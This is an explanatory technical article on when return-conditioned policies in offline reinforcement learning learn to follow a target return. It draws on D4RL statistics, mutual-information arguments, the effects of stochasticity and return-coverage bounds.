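# How the spread of returns in a dataset determines whether a return-conditioned policy learns to follow its target

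## How a policy is trained to follow a target return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. At each step the program, or agent, observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions or into probabilities over actions. Normally the agent improves by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead learn a policy from a fixed dataset that other agents recorded, without taking any new actions. This is most appealing in fields like robotics, driving and medicine, where experiments are costly and old logs are plentiful.

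A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, written as a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the sum of all its rewards, and its return-to-go at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. A trajectory with rewards 2, 0 and 5 has a return of 7 and returns-to-go of 7, 5 and 5. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the trajectories, which may be one program or a mixture of good and bad ones.

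Imitating a dataset that mixes good and bad trajectories copies the mistakes too. Return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) addresses this by training a policy to predict each recorded action from the state and the return that the trajectory earned. After training, the user supplies a high target return, hoping the policy will choose the actions that went with high returns in the data. What must the data contain for the policy to learn to depend on the target? When a trained policy ignores its target, does the failure come from the data or the model?

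### The training loss and the test-time procedure

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the training loss as

$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t} \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t, g(\tau)\big).$$

The sums run over every trajectory $\tau$ in the dataset and every step $t$ of that trajectory. The trajectory's return is $g(\tau)$, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g(\tau))$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. Nothing in this formula favours high returns. A trajectory that ended in disaster counts as much as a triumph, since it is a perfectly good example of how to earn a low return. Nothing in it favours using the return, either. If $g(\tau)$ does not help to predict the action, a policy that ignores it pays no penalty. (With unlimited data, the best policy under this loss is the behaviour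 policy, reweighted towards actions that more often led to the requested return.)

Most implementations give the policy the return-to-go instead of the whole return. The two carry the same information if the input also includes the rewards received so far.

At test time, the user sets an initial target $g_1$, and after each action the reward is subtracted from the current target. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) gives this update as $g_{t+1} = g_t - r_t$. With a target of 3,600 and a first reward of 3, the policy receives a target of 3,597 at the second step. If the policy collects reward too slowly, it keeps a large target with fewer steps left to reach it, and may encounter a combination of state and target that no recorded trajectory contains.

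Two designs account for most of the experiments. The Decision Transformer (DT), which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Decision Transformer*, uses the transformer architecture found in language models. Its input is the return-to-go, state and action from each of the last $K$ steps, with $K = 20$ for the locomotion tasks described below. DT outputs a single action and is trained on squared error, which Zheng and colleagues show to be a special case of the log-probability loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history may let the transformer identify which of several behaviour policies generated the actions. If so, DT can get information from the history that it would otherwise need to get from the return.

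The other design, RvS, has no history at all. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, join the current state and the target into one input and pass it through a plain feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Their target is an average,

$$\omega = \frac{1}{H-t+1}\sum_{t'=t}^{H} r_{t'},$$

the reward per remaining step, with $H$ fixed at the maximum episode length, so that an agent which falls over early collects zeros for the rest. They also built a version that takes a goal location in place of a return. The two can behave very differently: on a set of maze tasks the goal version averages 53.5 and the return version 25.6. A good maze score for "RvS" may therefore have nothing to do with returns.

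### The methods that RCSL competes with

Behaviour cloning is RCSL without the return input. It minimises $-\sum \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, so the trained policy imitates the behaviour policy, including its mistakes. This may be enough when the demonstrations come from experts. If the dataset mixes good and bad drivers, the policy imitates a blend of the two in every state where both appear. Behaviour cloning is also the natural control for testing whether an RCSL policy follows its target return, because an RCSL policy that ignores its return input is equivalent to a behaviour cloning policy.

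Filtered behaviour cloning discards the low-return trajectories and clones the rest. Emmons and colleagues keep the top 10 percent by return in locomotion tasks and, in the ant mazes, every trajectory that reached the goal. Chen and colleagues call their variant percentile behaviour cloning and try cut-offs from 10 to 100 percent. They point out that finding the best cut-off requires running the candidate policies in the environment, which an offline learner cannot do. The method uses returns only to select the training data, and the finished policy has no target input.

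Dynamic programming takes a different route. Q-learning, the form that matters here, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the best return-to-go available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and requires neighbouring steps to agree:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state (this is the version for a deterministic environment without discounting). The unit of learning is a single step, so a high value at the end of one trajectory can flow back into another trajectory that merely crosses it. Given recordings of A to B and of B to C, such a learner can work out how to get from A to C, which is the property known as stitching. The price is instability. The maximum tends to pick out actions whose values the network overestimates, and offline there is no new experience to correct it. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the usual rival in RCSL papers, counters this by holding its estimates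 below the true values, as Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*

### The D4RL datasets

D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, paired each dataset, typically a million steps, with a simulator for testing the finished policy. They put every score on a common scale:

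$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}.$$

A score of 0 is the average return of an agent that takes uniformly random actions, and a score of 100 is the average return of a domain-specific expert. Scores can exceed 100.

The locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, that earn reward for moving forward. The expert is an agent trained online with an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic. The datasets differ in who did the moving:

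- **Random**: a policy network with random initial weights and no training. Cloning this data gives Emmons and colleagues scores of 2.3, 4.8 and 1.7 on the three bodies, so the returns presumably sit close to zero.
- **Medium**: a million steps from one agent whose training stopped early.
- **Medium-replay**: everything that an agent experienced on its way up to the medium level, early flailing included.
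- **Medium-expert**: equal parts medium and expert data, two million steps in all.
- **Expert**: the fully trained agent. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes this data as high in return but narrow in the states and actions it covers.

*Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) gives average and best returns for three of the five types. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) lists the reference returns: −280 and 12,135 for HalfCheetah, −20 and 3,234 for Hopper, and 2 and 4,592 for Walker2d. The normalised columns below use both sets of figures.

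| Dataset | Trajectories | Average return | Best return | Average, normalised | Best, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah expert | 1,000 | 10,656 | 11,252 | 88 | 93 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 1,000 | 4,770 | 5,309 | 41 | 45 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 202 | 3,093 | 4,985 | 27 | 42 |
| Hopper expert | 1,027 | 3,511 | 3,759 | 109 | 116 |
| Hopper medium | 2,186 | 1,422 | 3,222 | 44 | 100 |
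| Hopper medium-replay | 2,041 | 467 | 3,193 | 15 | 99 |
| Walker2d expert | 1,000 | 4,921 | 5,012 | 107 | 109 |
| Walker2d medium | 1,190 | 2,852 | 4,227 | 62 | 92 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 1,093 | 683 | 4,132 | 15 | 90 |

On these figures, the medium agent is rather better than papers often describe it, which is about a third as good as the expert, especially for Walker2d. Datasets with the same name also differ greatly between bodies. Hopper's medium-replay data is mostly poor but includes a trajectory at expert level, while no trajectory in HalfCheetah's gets halfway to that level.

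A dataset can have a wide range of returns even when most of them are close together. *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) reports a lowest return of −310 for HalfCheetah medium, which makes the range wide, but the histogram in *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (2022) shows almost all returns in a narrow bell, with very low returns as rare outliers. Histograms in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) show widely varying returns for medium-replay and two separate peaks for medium-expert.

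Chen and colleagues set the usual target returns at 6,000 for HalfCheetah, 3,600 for Hopper and 5,000 for Walker2d, and Zheng and colleagues use the same numbers for medium and medium-replay data. The table shows that each target exceeds the best return in the corresponding medium and medium-replay datasets.

(Published statistics do not always agree. *Skill Decision Transformer* counts 1,801 trajectories in Hopper medium-replay, not 2,041, and Fu and colleagues list about half as many steps for it as the later table does. Emmons and colleagues note that a second version of the locomotion data fixed problems in the first, so scores from the two are not comparable.)

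In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A return is therefore a success label, and a normalised score is a success percentage. To make the data, Fu and colleagues trained a walking policy and used a planner to give it waypoints. In the basic dataset for the smallest maze, "umaze", the ant goes from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In the "diverse" datasets the start and goal are random, and in the "play" datasets people picked them by hand. *Skill Decision Transformer* reports success labels on about half of the umaze trajectories, 20 percent of medium-play, 12.5 percent of medium-diverse and 1.2 percent of umaze-diverse (about a dozen of 1,011). Yet plain cloning on umaze-diverse reaches the goal 45.6 percent of the time in Emmons and colleagues' runs, so the recorded ant evidently walked well enough but was mostly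 heading somewhere other than the rewarded goal.

Maze2D replaces the ant with a ball. During data collection, a planner drives the ball to a series of random goals, but the test uses a single fixed goal. A recorded return therefore presumably reflects how often the ball's route passed the test goal. A normalised score of 100 matches the performance of the controller that collected the data. Judging from Fu and colleagues' raw and normalised scores, 0 and 100 correspond to returns of roughly 24 and 162 in the smallest maze.

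In Pen, an Adroit task, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom twirls a pen. The "human" dataset has only 25 demonstrations. The "expert" dataset comes from a policy that first cloned demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning. That policy's return defines a score of 100. The "cloned" dataset is half demonstrations and half the output of a policy that imitates them. By the same arithmetic, scores of 0 and 100 correspond to returns of about 96 and 3,080.

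All of this data depends on simulator versions that nobody maintains any more. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, regenerated the D4RL datasets on current software and added a separate locomotion collection with stronger experts. Scores on the new datasets do not match the old ones. For the study of returns, the biggest change is in AntMaze, where the new ant succeeded more than 80 percent of the time during collection. Cloning on medium-play now scores 36.7, whereas Emmons and colleagues got 0.0 on the original. Failures dominated the old AntMaze data, so an RCSL result on it may well not carry over to the new version.

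### Dependence, alignment and performance

In a simple example, each game consists of one pull of one of two levers. The left lever gives a return of 10 and the right gives 4. If the dataset has plenty of pulls of each, one trained policy might pull left for a target of 10 and right for a target of 4, hitting both targets. Another might pull right for any target up to 9 and left above that. Its choice also depends on the target, but a target of 8 produces a return of 4. If the dataset contains only left pulls, the trained policy pulls left whatever the target, so it always gets the maximum return without using the target.

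Target dependence is how much the policy's action distribution in a given state changes when the target changes. Return alignment is how closely the achieved return matches the target. Performance is the achieved return, regardless of the target. Return alignment at two different targets requires target dependence, because a policy that ignores its target earns the same return on average for both. A policy can achieve a high return without target dependence or return alignment.

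Bhargava and colleagues encountered the all-left-pulls case with a robot arm that lifts a block. On demonstrations from a single skilled operator, DT, a similar transformer without the return input, and ordinary behaviour cloning all scored 100. The equal scores show that DT's target return was unnecessary on this data, though they don't prove that it had no effect on DT's actions. On machine-generated data of mixed quality, DT scored well above the transformer without returns.

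A high score on mixed data does not prove that a policy depends on its target return. On Walker2d medium-expert, Emmons and colleagues report 106.0 for RvS, whose achieved return does shift with the target there, and 107.5 for plain behaviour cloning, which has no target. (Chen and colleagues' cloning run scored only 36.6 on that dataset, so the implementation matters a good deal.) Benchmark tables normally give one score per dataset, at one target that the experimenters chose. To test whether a policy depends on its target, experimenters have to vary the target and hold everything else fixed.

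## When the return tells the learner something about the action

A dataset can fail to teach a policy to follow its target even when the returns range from terrible to excellent. We can see why by working out what a perfect learner would do with unlimited data, which rules out the network and small samples as causes. If even that learner would ignore the target, the problem is in the data.

### The policy that unlimited data would produce

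Take all the recorded trajectories that passed through a state $s$ and earned a return $g$. They took various actions there, in proportions $P(a \mid s,g)$. On these examples, a policy $\pi$ has an average loss of

$$-\sum_a P(a \mid s,g)\log \pi(a \mid s,g) \;=\; H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the recorded actions are, and no policy can change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the recorded proportions, and it is zero only when the two match. The best policy therefore copies the proportions. Bayes' rule rewrites them as

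$$\pi^*(a \mid s,g) \;=\; P(a \mid s,g) \;=\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the behaviour policy's probability of taking action $a$, $P(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability of earning $g$ after that action, and $P(g \mid s)$ is the same probability averaged over the recorded actions.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive this formula for RCSL, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with probability densities for continuous returns. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) used the ratio earlier to measure how relevant an action was to an outcome. The ratio is above 1 if the action made the outcome more likely, below 1 if the action made it less likely, and 1 if the action made no difference.

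The target $g$ enters the formula only through that ratio. If every recorded action in $s$ leads to the same distribution of returns, the ratio is always 1 and the ideal policy is the behaviour policy, whatever the target. If two recorded actions lead to different distributions, the ratio changes with the target, and so does the policy.

$P(g \mid s,a)$ reflects everything the behaviour policy did after the action as well as the effect of the action itself, so an action can predict a high return without causing it. Suppose the skilled drivers in a dataset always use their indicators and the careless ones never do. Indicating will then be correlated with high returns even on an empty road, where it makes no difference, and a policy given a high target will indicate there.

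The formula also has a gap. If nobody ever earned $g$ from $s$, the ratio is zero over zero, and Wachi and colleagues note that the policy is undefined there. A network will still output some action for such a target, but the data had no say in which one. (How often a return must occur before a finite dataset is good enough is the problem of return coverage.)

### How much the return input lowers the loss

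A real network learns to use its return input only if doing so reduces the training loss. The lowest possible log-loss without the return is $H(A \mid S)$, the average unpredictability of the action given the state. With the return, it is $H(A \mid S,G)$. The saving is the difference:

$$H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S,G) \;=\; I(A;G \mid S) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{P(a \mid s,g)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\right].$$

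This is the conditional mutual information between action and return given the state, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines as a difference of entropies of this form. The expression on the right is the average divergence between the policy conditioned on the return and the one that is not. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) derives the same identity with an image in place of the return.

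Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate $I(A;G \mid S)$ as the average difference between the distribution of returns after a particular action and the distribution for the state as a whole. Mutual information is symmetric, so this is also the amount of information the return gives about the action. They call a problem information-sparse if this amount is close to zero for every policy that a learner might start with.

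The saving is never negative. It cannot exceed $H(A \mid S)$, so it is zero when the behaviour policy always takes the same action in a given state. It also cannot exceed $H(G \mid S)$, the unpredictability of the return once the state is known.

Squared loss needs its own version, since DT uses log-loss only for discrete actions, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the mean recorded action, and the remaining loss is the variance around it. Write $\mu(s,g)$ for the mean action among trajectories that passed through $s$ and earned $g$. By the law of total variance, the saving in state $s$ is

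$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s,g)\big] \;=\; \mathrm{Var}_g\big(\mu(s,g)\big),$$

the variance of the mean action across returns. (If an action has several components, add up their variances.)

Using the return lowers a policy's squared loss only if the *mean* action changes with the return. Suppose a rock blocks the road. Half of the trajectories earn a return of 1 by swerving, equally often to the left (−1) and to the right (+1). The other half earn 0 by driving straight on (0). The return is very informative about the action, and using it would cut the log-loss by 0.693. But the mean action is 0 for both returns, so using the return does not lower the squared loss, and a policy that outputs a single action will drive into the rock whatever its target. The failure comes from the loss and the form of the output, not from the data.

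### One state, two actions

The table covers a single state with a good action that usually earns 1 and a bad action that usually earns 0. It varies how often the dataset contains the bad action and how reliably each action earns its usual return. Log-loss savings are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The squared loss is computed with the good action coded as 1 and the bad action as 0.

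| Share of bad action | Usual return earned | Log-loss saving | Squared-loss saving | Good action at target 1 | Good action at target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | always | 0.693 | 0.250 | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | always | 0.199 | 0.048 | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | always | 0.056 | 0.010 | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 90% of the time | 0.368 | 0.160 | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 90% of the time | 0.080 | 0.012 | 99% | 68% |

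When the two actions are equally common in the dataset and returns are reliable, the return reveals the action completely. Knowing the return removes $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats of uncertainty about the action, which is all the uncertainty in a fair coin flip.

As the bad action gets rarer, the ideal policy still switches actions completely when the target changes from 1 to 0, but learning to do so reduces the average loss by less. The reduction is twelve times smaller in the third row than in the first. When the bad action has a 1% share, using the return lowers the loss by only 0.01 nats on each of 99 examples out of 100, because the good action was already a safe guess, and by 4.6 nats on the remaining one. A network trained briefly or with heavy regularisation could plausibly never learn to switch. That would strictly be a failure of the model, because the data do determine the right answer,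 but data like these make it more likely.

Noise causes a different problem because it changes the ideal policy. When each action gives its usual return only 90% of the time, the saving drops to $\ln 2 - H(0.1) = 0.368$, where $H(0.1)=0.325$ is the entropy of an event with a 10% chance. Even a perfect learner with a target of 0 then takes the good action 10% of the time.

The last row combines the two problems. Of every 1,000 recorded attempts, 140 earn nothing. Only 45 of those used the bad action, and the other 95 used the good action but earned nothing by chance. A perfect learner given a target of 0 therefore takes the good action 68% of the time. Someone testing this policy might well conclude that the network had failed to learn, even though it reproduces the proportions in the data exactly.

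In these calculations, the savings don't depend on the size of the gap between the returns. Returns of 1,000 and 0, 1 and 0, or 1 and 0.99 all give the same savings, because the ideal learner only needs to be able to tell the returns apart. A real network may have trouble distinguishing 1 from 0.99, but that again is a limit of the model.

### Where the spread of returns comes from

If a wide gap between returns is not enough, what about a large variety of them? The answer follows from the chain rule for mutual information. Let $h_t$ be everything recorded up to and including the state at step $t$. A complete trajectory determines its return, so all the uncertainty about the return must resolve somewhere along the way:

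$$H(G) \;=\; \underbrace{I(G;s_1)}_{\text{starting state}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_t I(G;a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{actions}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_t I(G;\,r_t,s_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t)}_{\text{luck}}.$$

Only the sum over actions reduces the training loss, at least for a policy that sees the whole history. The returns in a dataset can vary widely even when all of that variation comes from the other two terms.

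The identity also puts a ceiling on the total saving, however long the trajectories are. At the AntMaze success rates given earlier, $H(G)$ is about 0.69 nats for the basic umaze dataset and 0.065 for umaze-diverse. A policy with full memory could save no more than that over an entire walk of hundreds of steps. (RvS cannot remember the past, so it may save something afresh at every step, and the ceiling applies to each step separately.)

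**All returns are equal.** Here $H(G)$ is zero, and so is everything on the right-hand side. AntMaze walks that all miss the goal have equal returns, even if some come much closer than others. Adding a constant reward to every step doesn't help, because the agent would get feedback at every step but learn nothing from it. Arumugam and colleagues use this example to show that a lack of non-zero rewards is not the real difficulty. A reward for getting closer to the goal would help, because actions would then affect the return.

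**Returns vary only with luck or the starting state.** Suppose delivery robots lose one point per metre travelled. Some start 5 metres from the door and others 50, and all drive straight there with slight random wobbles that don't affect the return. The returns differ tenfold, but once the policy knows where the robot is, knowing the return doesn't help it predict which way the robot wobbled. For an example of pure luck, suppose gamblers choose at random between two slot machines that each have a 10% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pay nothing. The returns vary, but the ideal policy for a target of 100 still chooses at random, which is correct because neither machine is better.

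**The state already reveals the return.** In this case, earlier actions may have strongly affected the return. Suppose a good walker and a bad walker start from the same position and first move differently at the third step. If their postures never overlap after that, posture alone predicts the return from the fourth step on. $H(G \mid S)$ is then zero in all those later states, and the target can matter only in the state where the walkers diverged. The actions in a dataset may therefore depend strongly on the return in a few states and not at all in thousands of others, which is why it matters whether good and bad trajectories share states.

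These cases differ in what the data imply about other targets. With the slot machines, both returns occur in the same state and the recorded choices are the same for both, so the policy learns from the data to ignore its target. When all returns are equal, or the state reveals the return, the state never appears with any other return, so the formula is undefined for other targets. The network may or may not respond to them, and either behaviour fits the data equally well.

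### When luck passes for skill

The slot machines are harmless because luck alone determines the return. Problems arise when actions and luck both affect it. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. The first has a 1% chance of a return of 100 and otherwise returns 0. The second always returns 10. Every trajectory with a return of 100 took the first action, so an RCSL policy with a target of 100 always takes it and gets an average return of 1. This policy depends on its target as strongly as any policy could, but its return alignment is very poor.

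Here the user could simply ask for 10. But there are also cases where no target works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one in which a good lever pays 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a bad lever pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$, while the behaviour policy pulls the good lever only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. Given a target of 1, the Bayes formula yields

$$\pi^*(\text{good} \mid g=1) = \frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)+(1-\epsilon)\epsilon} = \frac12.$$

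The good lever's better odds exactly cancel its rarity, so an RCSL policy with a target of 1 pulls each lever half the time. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that policy earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.18 for cloning the data and 0.9 for always pulling the good lever. A target of 0 is worse, since it leads to the bad lever about 99% of the time. The return therefore carries information about the action, and using it beats cloning, but the policy still falls far short of always pulling the good lever. Yang and colleagues ran this problem with 1,000 samples at several values of $\epsilon$, and both RCSL and filtered behaviour cloning were indifferent between the levers every time.

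Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, argue that this is a general flaw in conditioning on returns. A trajectory's return may be due to luck, and a policy can copy the trajectory's actions but not its luck. They prove that a policy can reliably achieve an outcome it is conditioned on only if that outcome is independent of the environment's randomness, meaning that knowing the outcome does not help predict how the environment will respond to an action. A return of 100 in the example above fails this test, because knowing that a trajectory had that return reveals that the 1% event occurred.

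The ESPER method replaces each trajectory's own return with the estimated average return of a cluster of similar trajectories, then trains a policy on those averages in the usual way. The clustering is adversarial. One network assigns trajectories to clusters that help predict the agent's actions, and it is penalized if the clusters also help a second network predict the environment's next state. Lucky and unlucky trajectories with the same actions should therefore end up in the same cluster.

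In the example with returns of 100 and 10, successful clustering would produce averages of 1 and 10, and a policy conditioned on the highest average would take the safe action. With the two identical slot machines, the averages would all be the same, so no spread would remain. In terms of the chain rule, ESPER is meant to remove the spread due to luck before training, leaving only the spread that the agent's actions can account for.

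Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a small gambling problem, the tile game 2048, and Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random. In all of them its achieved returns matched the targets much better than those of plain return conditioning. Its best performance also compared well with that of value-based methods, which handle luck by averaging over it. (For plain return conditioning on Connect Four, the paper has a score of 0.8 in a table but at most 0.2 in the text, so the size of ESPER's lead there is unclear.)

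Yang and colleagues object that ESPER handles random transitions but not random rewards, and that it still conditions on a single number. Two clusters with quite different behaviour can have the same average return, and the policy will then blend them. At the rock in the road, swerving left and swerving right would earn the same average return, so clustering would not stop a single-output policy from averaging the two actions.

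Their own method replaces the return input with a learned summary $z$ of each trajectory's future. Given the history and the action, $z$ must have zero mutual information with the next reward and the next state. The policy's average return for a given $z$ equals the predicted value of that $z$ if this constraint holds, the data match the environment and training is perfect. At test time, the method samples many values of $z$ and uses the one with the highest predicted value, so the user does not set a target return. It found the better lever at every value of $\epsilon$ tested.

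How much luck harms a return-conditioned policy also depends on the rest of the data. On FrozenLake, a grid where the agent slips sideways at random, Yang and colleagues mixed random actions into data from a trained agent. When 30 percent of the actions were random, Decision Transformer did about as well as their method. At 70 percent, Decision Transformer had little advantage over behaviour cloning, while their method still learned a reasonable policy.

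A learner can ignore the return wherever luck dominates it, instead of removing luck from the return. Li, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, train two transformers to predict the remaining return of a drive, but only one receives the latest state. If their predictions differ sharply, something outside the driver's control, such as another car's move, has just changed the outcome. The difference estimates the luck term at that step. Where it exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the return with a dummy input, and the policy imitates the recorded driver. Elsewhere, the method uses the sum of rewards up to the next uncertain stretch, because returns over 1,000 steps proved less predictable than returns over 100. In the driving simulator CARLA, the method beat strong baselines by 5.2 points in familiar scenarios and 6.5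 in new ones. Because it changes both where the policy receives a return and how far ahead that return reaches, the overall score does not isolate the effect of hiding the return.

### When the state gives the answer away

The cleanest experiments on states that reveal the condition use robot policies that take a written instruction instead of a target return, with the camera image as the state. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that robot datasets often repeat the same task in the same scene, so a picture of a cabinet practically implies "open the cabinet". They derive the ceiling from earlier for this setting, showing that the mutual information between instruction and action, given the image, cannot exceed the entropy of the instruction given the image. If the image determines the instruction, that mutual information is zero.

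They then trained a policy without any instructions on LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of simulated tasks. In three of the suites, each scene goes with a single task, and the policy succeeded 90.2, 99.6 and 86.0 percent of the time, against 97.8, 98.8 and 92.0 percent with instructions. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, several tasks share the same scene, and success fell from 97.4 to 9.8 percent. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found nearly the same drop with a different policy, from 95.8 to 9.2 percent, which is about what a random choice among the suite's ten tasks would achieve. All four suites contain many different instructions, but only LIBERO-Goal's vary within a scene, just as returns have to vary within a state for a policy to learn to follow its target.

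These experiments show when a policy can do without its instruction, but not whether a policy that has the instruction will ignore it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested this directly by keeping the starting scene fixed and swapping in another task's instruction. On LIBERO-Object, where the layout predicts the task, the policy OpenVLA-OFT ignored the new instruction, but another policy, π0.5, did not. The layout made the instruction redundant for both, so the difference presumably comes from the models or their earlier training. A redundant instruction gives a model no incentive to learn to depend on it, but the model may still do so.

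### An estimate on D4RL

On D4RL, the quantity to measure would be $I(A;G \mid S)$, the mutual information between action and return-to-go at each state. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) gives a neural estimate of the mutual information between return-to-go and action on the medium datasets, which was lower on average for Hopper than for HalfCheetah or Walker2d. However, this estimate does not condition on the state. If both the return and the action can be inferred from the robot's posture, they will be strongly related across the dataset but unrelated given the posture.

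A large DT with random initial weights, given only the current step, scored −0.3 on Hopper medium, against 49.2 on HalfCheetah and 35.6 on Walker2d. In the same experiment, a model first trained on language scored 81.3 on Hopper with the same data and one-step input. A single step evidently contained enough information to hop well, so the score of −0.3 looks like a failure of the model. The estimate was meant to explain that score differently, on the grounds that a single step of Hopper data contains too little information and the model needs the history.

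## How often the data must contain the target return

The ideal policy is undefined for a return that nobody earned from the current state. If one trajectory in a million earned it, the ideal policy exists, but a learner may need millions of trajectories to find out what it is. Return coverage measures how rare a target is in this sense. It is the probability that the behaviour policy earns the target from a given state,

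$$\alpha(s) = P_\beta(g = f(s) \mid s),$$

where $f(s)$ is the target in state $s$ and $g$ is the return-to-go. If 1,000 recorded drives pass through a junction and 20 of them go on to earn exactly 50, the coverage of a target of 50 at that junction is about 2 percent. A histogram of returns for the whole dataset can't reveal this number. Half of all the drives might earn 50 without any of them passing through the junction.

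Brandfonbrener and colleagues built their theory of RCSL around return coverage. One of their theorems is about the ideal policy that unlimited data would produce, and another is about the policy learned from a finite dataset.

### The guarantee with unlimited data

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and a trajectory has $H$ steps, so no return exceeds $H$. Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

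1. From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns the target with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. The environment is nearly deterministic. After any action in any state, the reward and next state take their usual values except with probability at most $\epsilon$. (The starting state can be random.)
3. The target is consistent, meaning that it falls by exactly the reward received: $f(s) = f(s') + r$. The usual test-time update does this.

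The average return $J$ of the ideal policy then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

The main step of the proof is a cancellation, which is easiest to see in a game with no randomness of its own. In one such game, an agent can take or leave a coin worth 1 at each of two steps, and the recorded agents took each coin with probability 1/2. Given a target of 1, the ideal policy also takes the first coin with probability 1/2, because half of the recorded agents that earned 1 did so. If it takes the coin, its target drops to 0, and it leaves the second coin because every recorded agent with 0 left to earn did the same. If it leaves the first coin, its target stays at 1 and it takes the second. Either way, it finishes with exactly 1.

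In general, the Bayes formula gives the probability that the policy produces a sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_H$ as

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} \beta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\frac{P_\beta(g_t = f(s_t) \mid s_t, a_t)}{P_\beta(g_t = f(s_t) \mid s_t)}.$$

In a deterministic environment with a consistent target, earning $f(s_t)$ after action $a_t$ is the same event as earning $f(s_{t+1})$ from the next state, so each numerator cancels with the denominator of the next factor. The product reduces to the behaviour policy's probability of the whole sequence divided by $\alpha(s_1)$ if the sequence earns the target, and to zero if it doesn't. The ideal policy is therefore the behaviour policy restricted to action sequences that earn the target.

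Randomness makes each cancellation slightly wrong. The error per step is about $\epsilon$, which the division by $\alpha$ magnifies, and it accumulates over $H$ steps. A missed target costs at most $H$, which gives the factor $H^2$. (The printed proof is loose at this point, because it adds the same error to every action sequence without counting the sequences. Weighting the error in each state by the coverage there, as Wachi and colleagues do in a related proof, leads to a bound of the same form.)

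With $H = 1{,}000$, the bound gives these numbers:

| Chance of a random deviation per step | Coverage of the target | Largest shortfall allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything above 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 102 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1,020 |

The bounds in the last two rows guarantee nothing, since no policy can fall short by more than 1,000. Over 1,000 steps, about one trajectory in 1,000 contains a random deviation. In the third row, one trajectory in 100 earns the target, so up to a tenth of those successes may have involved luck that a policy can't reproduce. That tenth contributes 100 to the bound, and the smaller term adds the remaining 2. The theorem is useful, roughly, only if the target return is much more common in the data than lucky trajectories are.

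Simple examples show that the dependence on $\epsilon/\alpha$ is real. If an agent has only one action, which pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$, a target of 1 has coverage $\epsilon$, and the policy falls short by $1-\epsilon$. No policy could do better in this example, but a better policy does exist in the earlier problem with the good and bad levers. In that problem, a target of 1 has coverage $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, so $\epsilon/\alpha$ is about one half, and the policy falls short by exactly one half.

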